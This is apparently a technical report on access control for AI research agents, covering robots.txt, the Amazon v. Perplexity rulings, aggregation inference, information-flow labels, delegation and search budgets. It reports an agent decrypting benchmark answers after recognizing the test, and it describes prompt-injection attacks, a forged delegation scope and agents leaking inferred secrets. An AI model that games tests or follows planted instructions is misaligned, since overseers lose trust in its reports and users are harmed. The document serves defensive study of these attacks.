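Most owners who want to keep AI systems out start with robots.txt, a plain text file at a standard address on their site. The convention dates from 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022 as RFC 9309. A short file might contain:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
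Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data. Under the first rule, it should fetch nothing. Under the second, every other crawler should stay out of one folder. A crawler that follows the standard uses the group of rules with its own name, or the general group if there is none. Within that group, it applies the longest rule that matches the page's address. If the site has no robots.txt file, the crawler may fetch anything. If the server fails when the crawler requests the file, the crawler must not fetch anything from the site.

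A robots.txt file can't stop a program from fetching a page. RFC 9309 states that its rules are not a form of access authorization, and an owner who needs secrecy has to use a password or something similar. Listing a private folder in robots.txt also shows everyone where it is. An operator can still enforce the rules on its own agent by having the harness check robots.txt before each read.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured how bots responded to increasingly strict rules, from a request to slow down to a ban on the whole site. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Crawlers for search-engine optimization, which helps sites rank higher in search results, complied most. AI assistants and AI search crawlers were close behind, which surprised the researchers because press reports had described AI bots ignoring the rules. Operators' promises didn't reliably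 predict compliance. The study lists PerplexityBot among the bots that openly declined to respect robots.txt, yet its compliance was fairly high, while BrightEdge promised to respect the file and often didn't.

For the total ban, the study divided a bot's requests for robots.txt by all its requests, so a bot that requests only that file scores 1. The measure is slightly odd because a bot that takes one forbidden page scores 0.5 if it checks the file once beforehand, but 0.9 if it checks nine times. Bots can also be misidentified. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier work that found moderate compliance among AI bots and traced some violations to spoofing, in which one program uses another's name. Spoofing makes the bot whose name is used look less compliant than it is. Bots that pose as ordinary browsers may not be counted at all, which can make overall compliance look better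 than it is.

### Reading on a user's behalf

RFC 9309 covers crawlers, which are programs that visit sites automatically. It has no separate rule for programs that fetch a page because a person has just asked a question, and developers have disagreed about whether robots.txt applies to such programs. In 2025, according to the companies' documentation, Perplexity's fetcher for user requests generally ignored the file, while Anthropic's obeyed it.

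The case for ignoring robots.txt is that the agent acts as the user's browser. A person may open a public page in any browser, have software read it aloud, or ask a friend to summarize it, and nobody expects them to check robots.txt first. If site owners could forbid the software, they could also decide which tools their readers use, and a large company could shut out competitors. When Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping agent, Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

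Publishers reply that automated reading differs from human reading in scale and in what the site gets back. A person with a question might open three articles, see the advertisements and perhaps subscribe, while an agent might open fifty and give its user a summary that leaves little reason to visit any of them. If a thousand people each ask one such question, the sites serve 50,000 pages and may get almost no human readers. The publishers still pay for the reporting and the servers, and if enough of them lose their income this way, agents will also have less to read.

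Comparing an agent to a browser works well when a user gives it an address and asks for a summary, since the user chose the page and could have opened it anyway. The comparison is much weaker when a research agent writes its own queries and picks fifty pages its user has never heard of. This is close to crawling, even though a person started it. It therefore seems better to test whether the user chose the page than whether a user made the request, although RFC 9309 does not make this distinction.

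### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The most important American ruling so far on agents' access to websites is the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), which concerns shopping. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can search for products in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that it did not permit this. According to the ruling, the dispute centers on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string, a line of text identifying the agent, which would have let Amazon block it.

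Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out while the case continued. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had permission from customers, but not from Amazon, to enter the customers' accounts. The appeals court suspended the order and then overturned it on August 4.

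The appeals court decided only who had accessed Amazon's computers, not whose permission counts. To violate the federal law, a person must intentionally access a computer, and the Supreme Court has read "access" as entering the system or part of it. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool, and that Perplexity does not access them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

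Amazon had relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, which kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The judges said the earlier court had assumed there was access without discussing the question. They added that because the federal law is mainly criminal, courts must resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favor. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

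The ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent is narrower than Rijo (2026) suggests in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, where he writes that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and left open whether a developer could control an agent in a way that does count as access. Many research agents run in a data center and send page requests from the developer's own servers, so the reasoning about the user's browser does not clearly protect them. The case also did not test copyright law.

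The court also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. If Amazon can prove that, the question of access may return, because the August ruling depended on the servers' behavior.

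Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon's spokesperson argued that such services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon's position under contract law is fairly strong because its customers have accepted its terms. A news site has a weaker position against an agent that reads a public page without an account, since the site would first have to show that somebody agreed to its terms.

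### Preferences, signatures and prices

A robots.txt rule covers whether a crawler may fetch a page, but an owner may care more about how the page is used afterwards. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an extra robots.txt line, introduced by Cloudflare, that states separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training. AI input covers giving a page to a model so that it can answer a question, which is what a retrieval agent does. An owner could therefore allow search and refuse both AI uses. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group to develop a common vocabulary for such preferences and ways to attach them to web content. Like robots.txt rules, these signals work only if the crawler or agent complies with them.

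A second IETF group has worked on Web Bot Auth, a way for agents to prove their identity. An agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public one. This would stop an impostor from using a well-known crawler's name. It would not force an agent to identify itself, so it would not resolve Amazon's complaint. A signature, like a login, also shows only who the agent is.

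Other schemes let site owners charge for access. Under Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system, launched as a trial in 2025, a site can respond to a crawler's request with a price, and the crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay. Really Simple Licensing, another 2025 project, lets owners publish machine-readable license terms, which can include payment for each crawl or each use in an answer. A retrieval agent can then read otherwise barred pages if its budget covers the price, but its operator has to decide how much a page is worth before the agent reads it.

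### How blocking skews the evidence

Suppose the agent investigating the supplier cannot open the incident register and searches the web instead. It finds ten pages about the supplier's record on deleting data. Six are favorable, come from the supplier and its partners, and are open to AI agents. The other four are trade-press reports of late deletions, and three of those are on sites that bar AI agents. An agent that follows these rules can read seven pages, only one of which is critical, so its share of critical pages is 14% rather than the 40% found across all ten.

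More generally, let c be the share of relevant pages that are critical, q the share of critical pages that the agent may read, and r the share of other pages that it may read. The critical share of its authorized view is

cq / (cq + (1 − c)r)

If q equals r, this equals c, so blocking leaves the agent with fewer pages but, on average, the right mixture. A difference between q and r skews the mixture, and a larger budget cannot correct it because the remaining permitted pages come from the same skewed collection.

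A company that wants AI systems to recommend its products benefits from letting their crawlers in, while a newspaper that depends on visits and subscriptions has a reason to keep them out, so we would expect newspapers to block them more often. The limited evidence on blocking is consistent with this. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* cites a count by Fletcher, which found that a large share of the most-used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawler at the end of 2023. Another study it cites found that new restrictions on popular sites surged and then grew more slowly, while a small but growing number of sites explicitly invited AI crawlers.

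These studies counted rules on websites but did not compare the answers of agents that obeyed the rules with those of agents that could read everything. Most treated AI crawlers as one group or focused on those that collect training data. A newspaper that bars GPTBot may still admit an agent answering a reader's question, so the counts could overstate how much a retrieval agent is barred from reading.

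The skew can also depend on who built the agent. An audit of websites used in popular training datasets found that restrictions rose rapidly in 2023 and 2024, and that site owners restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than other developers'. If owners treat retrieval agents the same way, two equally capable agents with the same question and budget could have different warrant limits, because one is allowed to read a newspaper that blocks the other.

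## Can permitted reads add up to a breach?

Even if a system checks each read separately, an agent can combine several documents that its user is allowed to read and work out something the user has no right to know. Security researchers call this aggregation inference.

Suppose the agent in the supplier example has a budget of seven reads and opens everything in its authorized view. The analyst it works for may not read the independent test report, but three of the permitted documents bear on what is in it:

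- The retention policy requires staff to retake the deletion course after a failed independent test or a change of database software, and at no other time.
- The training record shows that the whole operations team retook the course on May 12.
- The security certificate lists the supplier's database software, which hasn't changed since last year.

None of these is sensitive, and any two leave room for doubt. All three show that the supplier failed its independent test shortly before May 12, which is the main thing the analyst would have learned from the barred report. The agent has good evidence for this claim, and the claim answers the analyst's question. But whoever barred the report presumably didn't want the analyst to know the result.

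### Permission for a result

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, states the problem formally. An agent reads resources d₁ to dₙ, each of which the user may access, and a synthesis function f turns them into a result:

r = f(d₁, …, dₙ)

Checking each read determines whether the agent may read each of the n documents, but not whether the user may have the result, r, that the agent writes from them. Nobody has given r an owner or a policy because it didn't exist until the agent wrote it.

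Tallam argues that agents make an old problem harder because f is now a neural network with no formal specification. The agent also chooses its documents as it goes, so nobody can list the inputs beforehand, and the user may never find out which documents contributed.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, give three conditions for recognizing such a case: the conclusion is sensitive, no single source is enough to support it, and some combination of two or more sources is. The failed test meets all three.

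The analyst could have read the same three documents and reached the same conclusion, so it is partly right to say that nothing has leaked and that whoever gave the analyst access is at fault. But few analysts would think to compare a training record with a security certificate, while an agent can compare every file it has within minutes. Owners may have been relying, without realizing it, on the effort it takes a person to make such comparisons.

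The objection also fails when the answer goes to someone other than the user. In an example from Qiao and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to process an expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a lunch, the contacts list identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes "non-compete validity". The assistant infers that the user may be looking for a new job and mentions it in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

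### How often agents disclose what they infer

Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 tasks of this kind from invented data. Each task gives the model six tools. Two to five of them return information the task needs, along with a fragment of a sensitive conclusion that the task doesn't need. The model chooses its tools, receives their records and writes an answer, with no attacker involved.

Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two records to 93.4% when it depended on five. Spreading a secret over more records didn't protect it, though the tasks with more records may have given the models more hints.

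Four of the models disclosed the conclusion in 89.4% of tasks with reasoning turned off and 81.4% with it on. Instructions helped only a little. The best prompt, which told the models to include only what the task required, lowered the rate with reasoning on to 69.8%. Training one model to leave out such conclusions lowered its rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of tasks.

These figures don't show how often agents leak secrets in ordinary use, because every task contained a secret to find. A language model did the judging, although human reviewers agreed with about 90% of the decisions they checked. The results do show that a designer can't rely on the agent's model to notice when it has inferred too much.

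*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) found a similar weakness with single facts. Its agents could read details such as a user's income bracket but were not permitted to pass them to a particular tool. Stronger privacy instructions lowered the disclosure rate from 66.7% to 26.7%. With those instructions, two DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, but three Claude models still disclosed details in 8 of 18 sessions.

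### Older defenses

Statistical databases had this problem long before language models. Suppose a company's database gives salary totals but rejects any query about fewer than ten people. A user asks for the total salary of the 20 people in the finance department, then for the total for the 19 who are not the treasurer. The database permits both queries, and subtracting the second total from the first gives the treasurer's salary.

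Intelligence agencies worry about a similar risk, the mosaic effect, in which a rival assembles a classified fact from unclassified pieces. Qiao and colleagues trace their work to Pozen's 2005 article on this idea in American secrecy law and to Sweeney's 2002 work on identifying people in anonymous records. Sweeney studied how someone could do this by matching details such as birth date and postcode with those in another dataset that includes names.

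An agent with web access can do this matching itself. In an example from *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a researcher posts an acceptance email from a security conference with the name hidden and mentions that it is a first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the poster's city. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with authors and affiliations. An agent that reads all of this may be able to name the poster, and no permission check would stop it because every page is public.

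Some of the older defenses carry over to agents better than others:

| Defense | Original use | With a retrieval agent |
|---|---|---|
| Query auditing | Keep a history of questions, and refuse one whose answer would reveal a record when combined with earlier answers | Keeping the history carries over, but nobody can calculate everything that a set of texts implies |
| Noise | Add small random errors to each total | Can work for statistics, but would ruin a contract date or a quotation |
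| Removing names | Publish records without identities | Weak, because the agent can match the records with other sources |
| A cap on questions | Limit how much one user can collect | A read budget does this, but three reads were enough in the supplier example |
| Forbidden combinations | Stop one person from seeing two datasets together | Carries over if somebody has foreseen the combination |

Surapani and colleagues also conclude that auditing and noise don't transfer directly to agents, which combine many kinds of source by reasoning in ordinary language. Forbidding combinations is more promising, but doing so document by document quickly becomes unmanageable. Seven documents can form 35 sets of three, while a thousand can form more than 166 million. In practice, the rules have to cover whole categories, such as "training records with test schedules".

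Tallam regards the general problem as unsolved. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, finds that controls on individual steps address this type of leak least. There is little work on defenses that cover many queries at once. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 31 of 64 attack papers as aiming at many queries or records at once, compared with 2 of 56 defense papers. Their count includes attacks that plant false documents as well as attacks that extract secrets.

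### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow labels track information after an agent has read it. Surapani and colleagues credit the theory to Denning's lattice model. A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a combined label that is just strict enough for both.

Suppose an auditor, who may read the test report, gives the agent the supplier question and then wants to send the answer to the purchasing analyst. The system handles this in three steps:

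1. Software labels each document with the groups that may read it.
2. When the agent merges documents, the software labels the result with only those groups that appear on every source's label.
3. Before anyone sends the result, the software checks the recipient against its label.

| Text | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Retention policy | Purchasing, audit, legal |
| Deletion log | Purchasing, audit |
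| Independent test report | Audit, legal |
| The agent's finished answer | Audit |

If R(d) is the set of groups that may read document d, the rule for the result is

R(r) = R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ)

The software therefore refuses to send the answer to the analyst. Rewording the test report doesn't remove the label, because the label follows the information rather than the exact words. Labels would also solve the problem of the stored answer that Alice's agent passed to Bob, since the answer would carry the restriction on the revenue data.

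The disadvantage is that one restricted source can restrict the whole report. The legal and purchasing departments are each allowed to read two of the three documents above, but neither is allowed to see the answer. The problem is worse for long reports. If a colleague has a 95% chance of being allowed to read each source, independently of the others, they have a 36% chance of being allowed to read a report with 20 sources and an 8% chance with 50.

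Labelling each paragraph separately doesn't work if one model has read everything before it starts writing. Nobody can reliably tell which documents influenced which sentence, so the safe assumption is that every document influenced every sentence. The operator can instead run the task again for the analyst, using only documents that the purchasing department may read, but the answer will be less complete. Alternatively, a person with the right authority can review the finished report and release it, though this takes time and reviewers can miss things.

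Labels also don't prevent the inference about the training course. The analyst is allowed to read the policy, the training record and the certificate, so "purchasing" appears on all three labels and on the combined one. Ordinary labels keep restricted text from people who aren't allowed to read it, but when a reader has access to every source, only a rule about the combination can block the inference.

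### A monitor that tracks dependencies

*Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, a monitor that can enforce both labels and rules about combinations. It keeps a graph of every message, tool call and tool result, with arrows showing which depended on which. When an agent proposes an action, software follows the arrows backward to find everything that led to it. It then checks the action and its history against rules written in advance, and allows or blocks the action. A blocked agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

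The graph shows whose information reached whom, even if it passed through several agents first. An ordinary log only lists events in order. If three agents work at once and one reads the test report, the log alone can't show whether another agent's summary drew on it.

One rule that Palumbo and colleagues tested lets an agent read both files from outsiders and sensitive internal files, but bars it from sending email outside the company after it has read both. They tested this with a file containing a planted instruction to send secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a written warning in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini sent the plans in all five trials. With PCAS it never did, under this rule or either of two alternatives, and it still completed a legitimate email task every time. The test covered only one scenario, with five trials for each setup.

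In a larger test, PCAS raised the share of runs that passed, which the paper calls policy compliance, from 48% to 93%. Three models each attempted six customer-service tasks five times with the policy written in the prompt and five times with PCAS enforcing it, for 90 runs under each condition. There were no policy violations with PCAS, and the six remaining failures came from mistakes such as leaving a passenger off a booking. The PCAS runs took about 20% longer but cost about 3% less, because the prompt no longer had to include the policy.

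The 48% and 93% figures that Tallam cites are weak evidence that tracking dependencies can help with aggregation inference. Palumbo and colleagues chose tasks that encourage a model to break a rule, such as cancelling a flight for a reason the airline doesn't accept. None of the six tasks involved a secret that could be inferred by combining harmless records. The result shows that software enforces a written rule more reliably than a prompt does, but someone still has to realize that training records and test schedules shouldn't be combined, and write the rule.

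### A page can supply facts but not permission

Prompt injection is partly a permission problem, because the planted instructions rely on the user's authority. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source that may authorize access. An agent can learn from a supplier's contract that an annex exists, and it can use a company directory to work out which of two people named Smith the user meant. Neither document can authorize the agent to open the annex or send the report to a third person.

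A retrieved page may change what the agent concludes and which permitted page it opens next, but it must not expand what the agent is permitted to do. Surapani and colleagues recommend enforcing this with two records, one of who granted which authority and one of where each piece of content came from. The system checks both before every tool call.

Keeping the user's words separate from other text is hard during a long task. When a conversation outgrows the model's input limit, many agents replace the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one of the transactions contains a planted request to pay an attacker. Progent, the rule-based system described earlier, refuses the payment because the user's question doesn't call for one. After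 compaction, though, the summary may contain the attacker's text, and a permission check that treats the summary as the user's words may allow the payment.

The paper proposes giving the agent and the permission check different inputs. The agent reads the summary, while the check receives only the user's own messages, which software authenticates on arrival and stores unchanged. This should suit research agents because they run for a long time and read a lot of text by strangers. It can't stop a page from supplying false facts, and an agent that really needs the annex still has to ask for it.

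### Passing permissions to sub-agents

Large research agents often divide their work among sub-agents, each of which needs some permissions of its own. If S₁ is the scope of the agent that delegates and S₂ is the scope it passes on, safe delegation requires

S₂ ⊆ S₁

so that a sub-agent never receives more than its parent has. Usually it should receive much less. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent summarize invoices from an inbox. The agent hands the work to a finance sub-agent but doesn't pass on the restriction to reading. If an email in the inbox contains a planted request for payment, the sub-agent may have the power to pay it.

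*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests a design meant to protect permissions as they pass from agent to agent. In the test, a fictional medical claim goes from a client to a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent. Each request carries its sender's signature and a separate record of what the patient's agent originally allowed. The researchers tried 15 attacks, including impersonating a sender, reusing an old request and changing the beneficiary, and the software rejected 14 of them.

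The successful attempt expanded the scope that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent by adding permission to approve the reimbursement. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order but never compared one scope with the next to see whether S₂ was inside S₁. Donno and colleagues tested one layer in isolation. In the whole system, an outsider would need the key that protects the record to make the same change.

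An insider could do more damage. In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent had the shared key so that it could add its own entry to the record. It changed the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, recalculated the protective code and sent the claim on. The claim passed every check because the code proved only that somebody with the key had written the record, and several agents had the key. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the original grantor's signature throughout the chain, or using credentials that each holder can narrow but not widen. The checks they tested took about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time, so adding another should cause little delay.

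Scope can also widen without an attacker. Tallam describes a commercial system that normally limited each session to one workspace. When the link to the workspace failed, the session continued with access to everything the user could reach. The engineers fixed this by making the request fail instead.

Even perfect narrowing doesn't prevent aggregation inference, because the agent that delegated the work collects all the answers. Three sub-agents could each read one document about the supplier, find nothing sensitive in it, and return a harmless summary to a parent that combines the summaries. Tallam cites an attack that deliberately splits a legitimate request into subtasks that are each harmless but together break the security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

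*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) proposes two defenses for groups of agents. In one, each agent considers what the questioner might be trying to learn before it answers. In the other, the agents discuss a suspicious question and vote on whether to block it. Both depend on models' judgment, which was poor on this task in tests by Qiao and colleagues. A parent agent's operator would do better to check the combined answer before releasing it, using rules that cover the combinations someone has anticipated.

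## What does a larger search budget buy?

A larger search budget lets an agent open permitted documents that it would otherwise have to leave unread. In the supplier example, the limit of four reads left three permitted documents unopened. In experiments, though, agents often don't use all of the extra budget, and some of the extra searches they do run make their answers worse.

### Calls, tokens, time and money

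A search budget can cap calls, tokens, time or money. A cap on calls limits how many sources the agent can consult but not how much text it reads, since one call might return a two-line extract and another a 200-page contract. A cap on tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads and writes, limits the total amount of text. A time cap suits a user who is waiting, but a slow website can use up the time without supplying any evidence. A spending cap is closest to what the operator cares about, but it requires software to estimate the price of each step before the agent takes it.

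Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, chose to cap calls. Calls directly limit how much outside information an agent can get, and it is hard to predict how many tokens a long task will need. In their formulation, each tool i has its own cap b_i, and c_i(x) is the number of times the agent calls that tool on question x. The aim is to find the agent design that maximizes

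the expected share of questions answered correctly

on the condition that c_i(x) ≤ b_i for every tool and every question. They calculate the cost of a question as

C(x) = c_token(x) + Σ c_i(x) P_i

where c_token(x) is the charge for tokens and P_i is the price of one call to tool i.

The token charge can easily exceed the other charges, because the model rereads its history at every step. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Suppose an agent makes 20 searches at one cent each. Each search adds 5,000 tokens to the history, and the model then reads the whole history and writes 500 tokens. The searches cost $0.20 and the writing costs $0.40, but the reading costs $8.40. With 40 searches, the total rises from $9 to $34. Discounts for recently processed text reduce this effect but don't remove it.

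The objective that Liu and colleagues use gives no credit for abstaining, since an agent that declines to answer scores zero, the same as one that answers wrongly. Suppose an agent has good evidence for 40 questions out of 100 and can guess the rest with a 10% chance of success. It scores 40 if it abstains on the other 60 and about 46 if it guesses. Most of the experiments below score accuracy in this way, so they show whether a larger budget produces more right answers, which is only part of what a user needs to know. (A later section covers rewards for abstention.)

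### Telling the agent and stopping it

An agent can plan around a budget only if it knows the limit, but knowing the limit doesn't guarantee that it will comply. In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, a talk about agents that maintain software at Anthropic, Malhotra (2026) estimates that one sentence of written guidance works about 80% of the time. A proxy, a program that all of the agent's requests pass through, can count the requests and reject any that exceed the limit. The proxy must also supply the agent's identity, because an agent that can choose its own name can get a fresh budget by changing it.

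A search budget is harder to enforce when several agents share it. Suppose three sub-agents share a budget of ten searches and have used nine. All three check the counter at the same moment, see one search left, and each run a search. The group has now made 12 searches, even though every sub-agent checked first.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this fault with a shared spending cap. Agents that checked the budget before spending but recorded the spending afterwards exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. Three designs that handled the shared budget properly, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never exceeded it. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets, from 21 software projects. The cases came from public complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is. A single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices.

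The remedy is to reserve before spending. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, a draft protocol, calculates

remaining = total − consumed − reserved

The software checks the remaining budget and reserves the search in one step that no other agent can interrupt. In the example, the first sub-agent reserves the last search, and the software refuses the other two. Just before the search is sent, the software changes its status from reserved to consumed. If the sub-agent then crashes and nobody can tell whether the search ran, it still counts against the budget. This occasionally counts a search that never ran, but it keeps the total within the cap.

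Reserving budget is simple for searches, because each one uses one call. It is harder for tokens, because nobody knows beforehand how much a model will write. *Agent libOS* (2026) reserves the maximum and adjusts for actual use later. Khan's default estimator reserved four to six times the actual cost, so agents working in parallel could reach the cap with most of their money unspent. The estimator also can't guarantee that reasoning models stay within the cap, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't cover.

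The operator also has to divide the budget, usually without knowing which part of the task will be hardest. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes holding back 10% to 15%, dividing the rest among the agents, and returning any unused budget to a shared pool. An operator with 100 searches and three sub-agents could hold back 10 searches and give each sub-agent 30. If one finished after 12, the other two could use its remaining 18.

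### The Budget Tracker experiment

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents do better when they can see their budget. Their agents had one tool for searching and another for opening pages. After every tool result, the Budget Tracker adds a short note with the number of calls to each tool that the agent has used and has left. It also provides general advice at the start on searching with a large or small budget.

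The main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. With a cap of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 12.6% to 14.6%. Both figures are averages of three runs and vary by about 1.2 points, so this difference alone could be due to chance. But accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, which is harder to explain by chance.

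The tracker made more difference than a tenfold increase in the cap:

| Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp | Cap per tool | Accuracy | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

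When the cap rose from 30 to 100, the agent without the tracker made hardly any more searches. It usually stopped because it had settled on an answer or was stuck, so most of the extra budget was never spent. (The next section looks at how agents decide to stop.)

With a cap of 10, the agent without the tracker also opened surprisingly few pages, fewer than one per question, and relied mostly on the short extracts in its search results. An extract can be enough to guess the right answer, but it often leaves out the qualifications and context that a claim depends on. The agent with the tracker opened almost twice as many pages under the same cap, which may have given its answers better support as well as making more of them correct.

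### Continue or pivot

Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system, BATS, which decides what to do with a possible answer based partly on the remaining budget. Suppose a question asks for a novelist who was born in a port, trained as a nurse and won a particular prize in 1987. When the agent proposes a name, BATS checks each clue and marks it as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. If the name satisfies every clue, BATS records a success. If the agent can't confirm the nurse training but the name looks promising and 60 searches remain, BATS continues investigating it. If somebody else won the prize, or too few searches remain, BATS switches to another line of search. When it continues or switches, it replaces the detailed history with a short summary, which saves tokens and helps the agent avoid repeating failed searches.

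With the same model and a cap of 100 calls per tool, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, about twice the ordinary agent's score. A version that stopped at the first answer to pass the check scored 18.7%. The two versions behave differently only after an answer passes, so most of the difference in their scores probably came from questions where the first answer to pass was wrong. In these cases BATS used the extra budget to reconsider an answer it had already accepted. The scoring counts only the final name, so BATS would score no higher if it told the user which clues it couldn't verify.

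These scores date from November 2025, and agents have since scored far higher on BrowseComp. *MaxSail* (Zeng, 2026) reports 86.9% in December 2026. MaxSail is a model trained for search, so budget management alone doesn't explain the improvement. Some high scores may also reflect leaked answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers have appeared in papers, blog posts and code repositories, where an agent can find them by searching. In some cases, Claude recognized the test and decrypted its answers.

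### Where extra searches stop helping

A simple model shows why returns diminish. Let f be the share of questions whose answers the agent's tools can reach, and p the chance that any one search finds a reachable answer. If searches are independent, the share answered after n searches is

f(1 − (1 − p)^n)

With f = 60% and p = 30%, the agent answers 39% of questions after three searches, 58% after ten and 60% after fifty. More searches can't take it past f, though wider access or a better search engine might. Real searches aren't independent. An agent that has misunderstood a question tends to keep searching for the wrong thing, so its accuracy can level off well below f.

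Experiments from 2026 show the same plateau, but at very different points. On fairly simple questions, *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026) found steady gains only up to about three searches. An agent in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) searched databases of linked facts, and its accuracy rose sharply as its cap went from 10 calls to 30, then levelled off. The lower cap often stopped the agent before it had finished. In the largest test, it ran out of budget on 118 of the 258 questions with 10 calls, but on only 11 with 30.

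On harder web questions, a larger search cap often changes accuracy little. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test based on Korean topics, doubling the cap from 10 searches to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1.0% and raised another's by 4.0%. Most models searched more on the questions they got wrong. Hard questions are likely to cause both more searches and more errors, so this doesn't mean that searching hurt the models' accuracy.

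*Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) raised an ordinary agent's limit from 10 decisions to 50 on 128 questions. The agent's success rate stayed between 31% and 39%, while the text it processed at its last step grew from 31,700 tokens to 141,600. Letting the agent process candidate results with programs helped more than raising the limit. At limits of 30 or more, this design's success rate was 12 to 13 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's, and it used about 40% fewer tokens at the last step.

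Stronger models may be able to use larger budgets. *DeepStress* (2026) found that several systems levelled off after a few calls, but systems with high reasoning effort kept improving. An operator therefore has to test the agent on the kind of question it will handle to find a sensible cap, rather than take one from someone else's experiment.

### Paying for better sources

Some sources charge for access, so an agent may have to choose between one expensive document and several free ones. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by assigning a price to each of 113.5 million web passages. Passages from open community sources such as Wikipedia cost 0 units, those from general websites cost 1, and those from professional or restricted sources cost 4. The units represent how hard a source is to access and have no dollar value. A language model sorted the 20,000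 largest sites into these price tiers, and the researchers assigned the remaining sites at random in the same proportions.

They first tried fixed rules for choosing passages. One treats the choice as a knapsack problem, like packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. If v_i is a passage's relevance, c_i its price and B the budget, the rule sets x_i to 1 for each passage it buys and 0 for the rest, so as to maximize

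Σ v_i x_i, provided that Σ c_i x_i ≤ B

Wu and colleagues tested five rules on five sets of questions with two models. In each of the 50 combinations, at least one increase in budget lowered the score, and only 10 combinations scored best with the largest budget. The model received at most 30 passages at any budget, so a larger budget mainly replaced cheap passages with expensive ones, which weren't reliably more useful.

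They then let the model act as an agent with a budget of 20 units per question. At each step it could buy one passage from a tier of its choice or stop and answer. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, the two models behaved very differently:

| Model | Average cost | Passages bought | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 2.5 | 49.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.47 | 12.5 | 46.77 |

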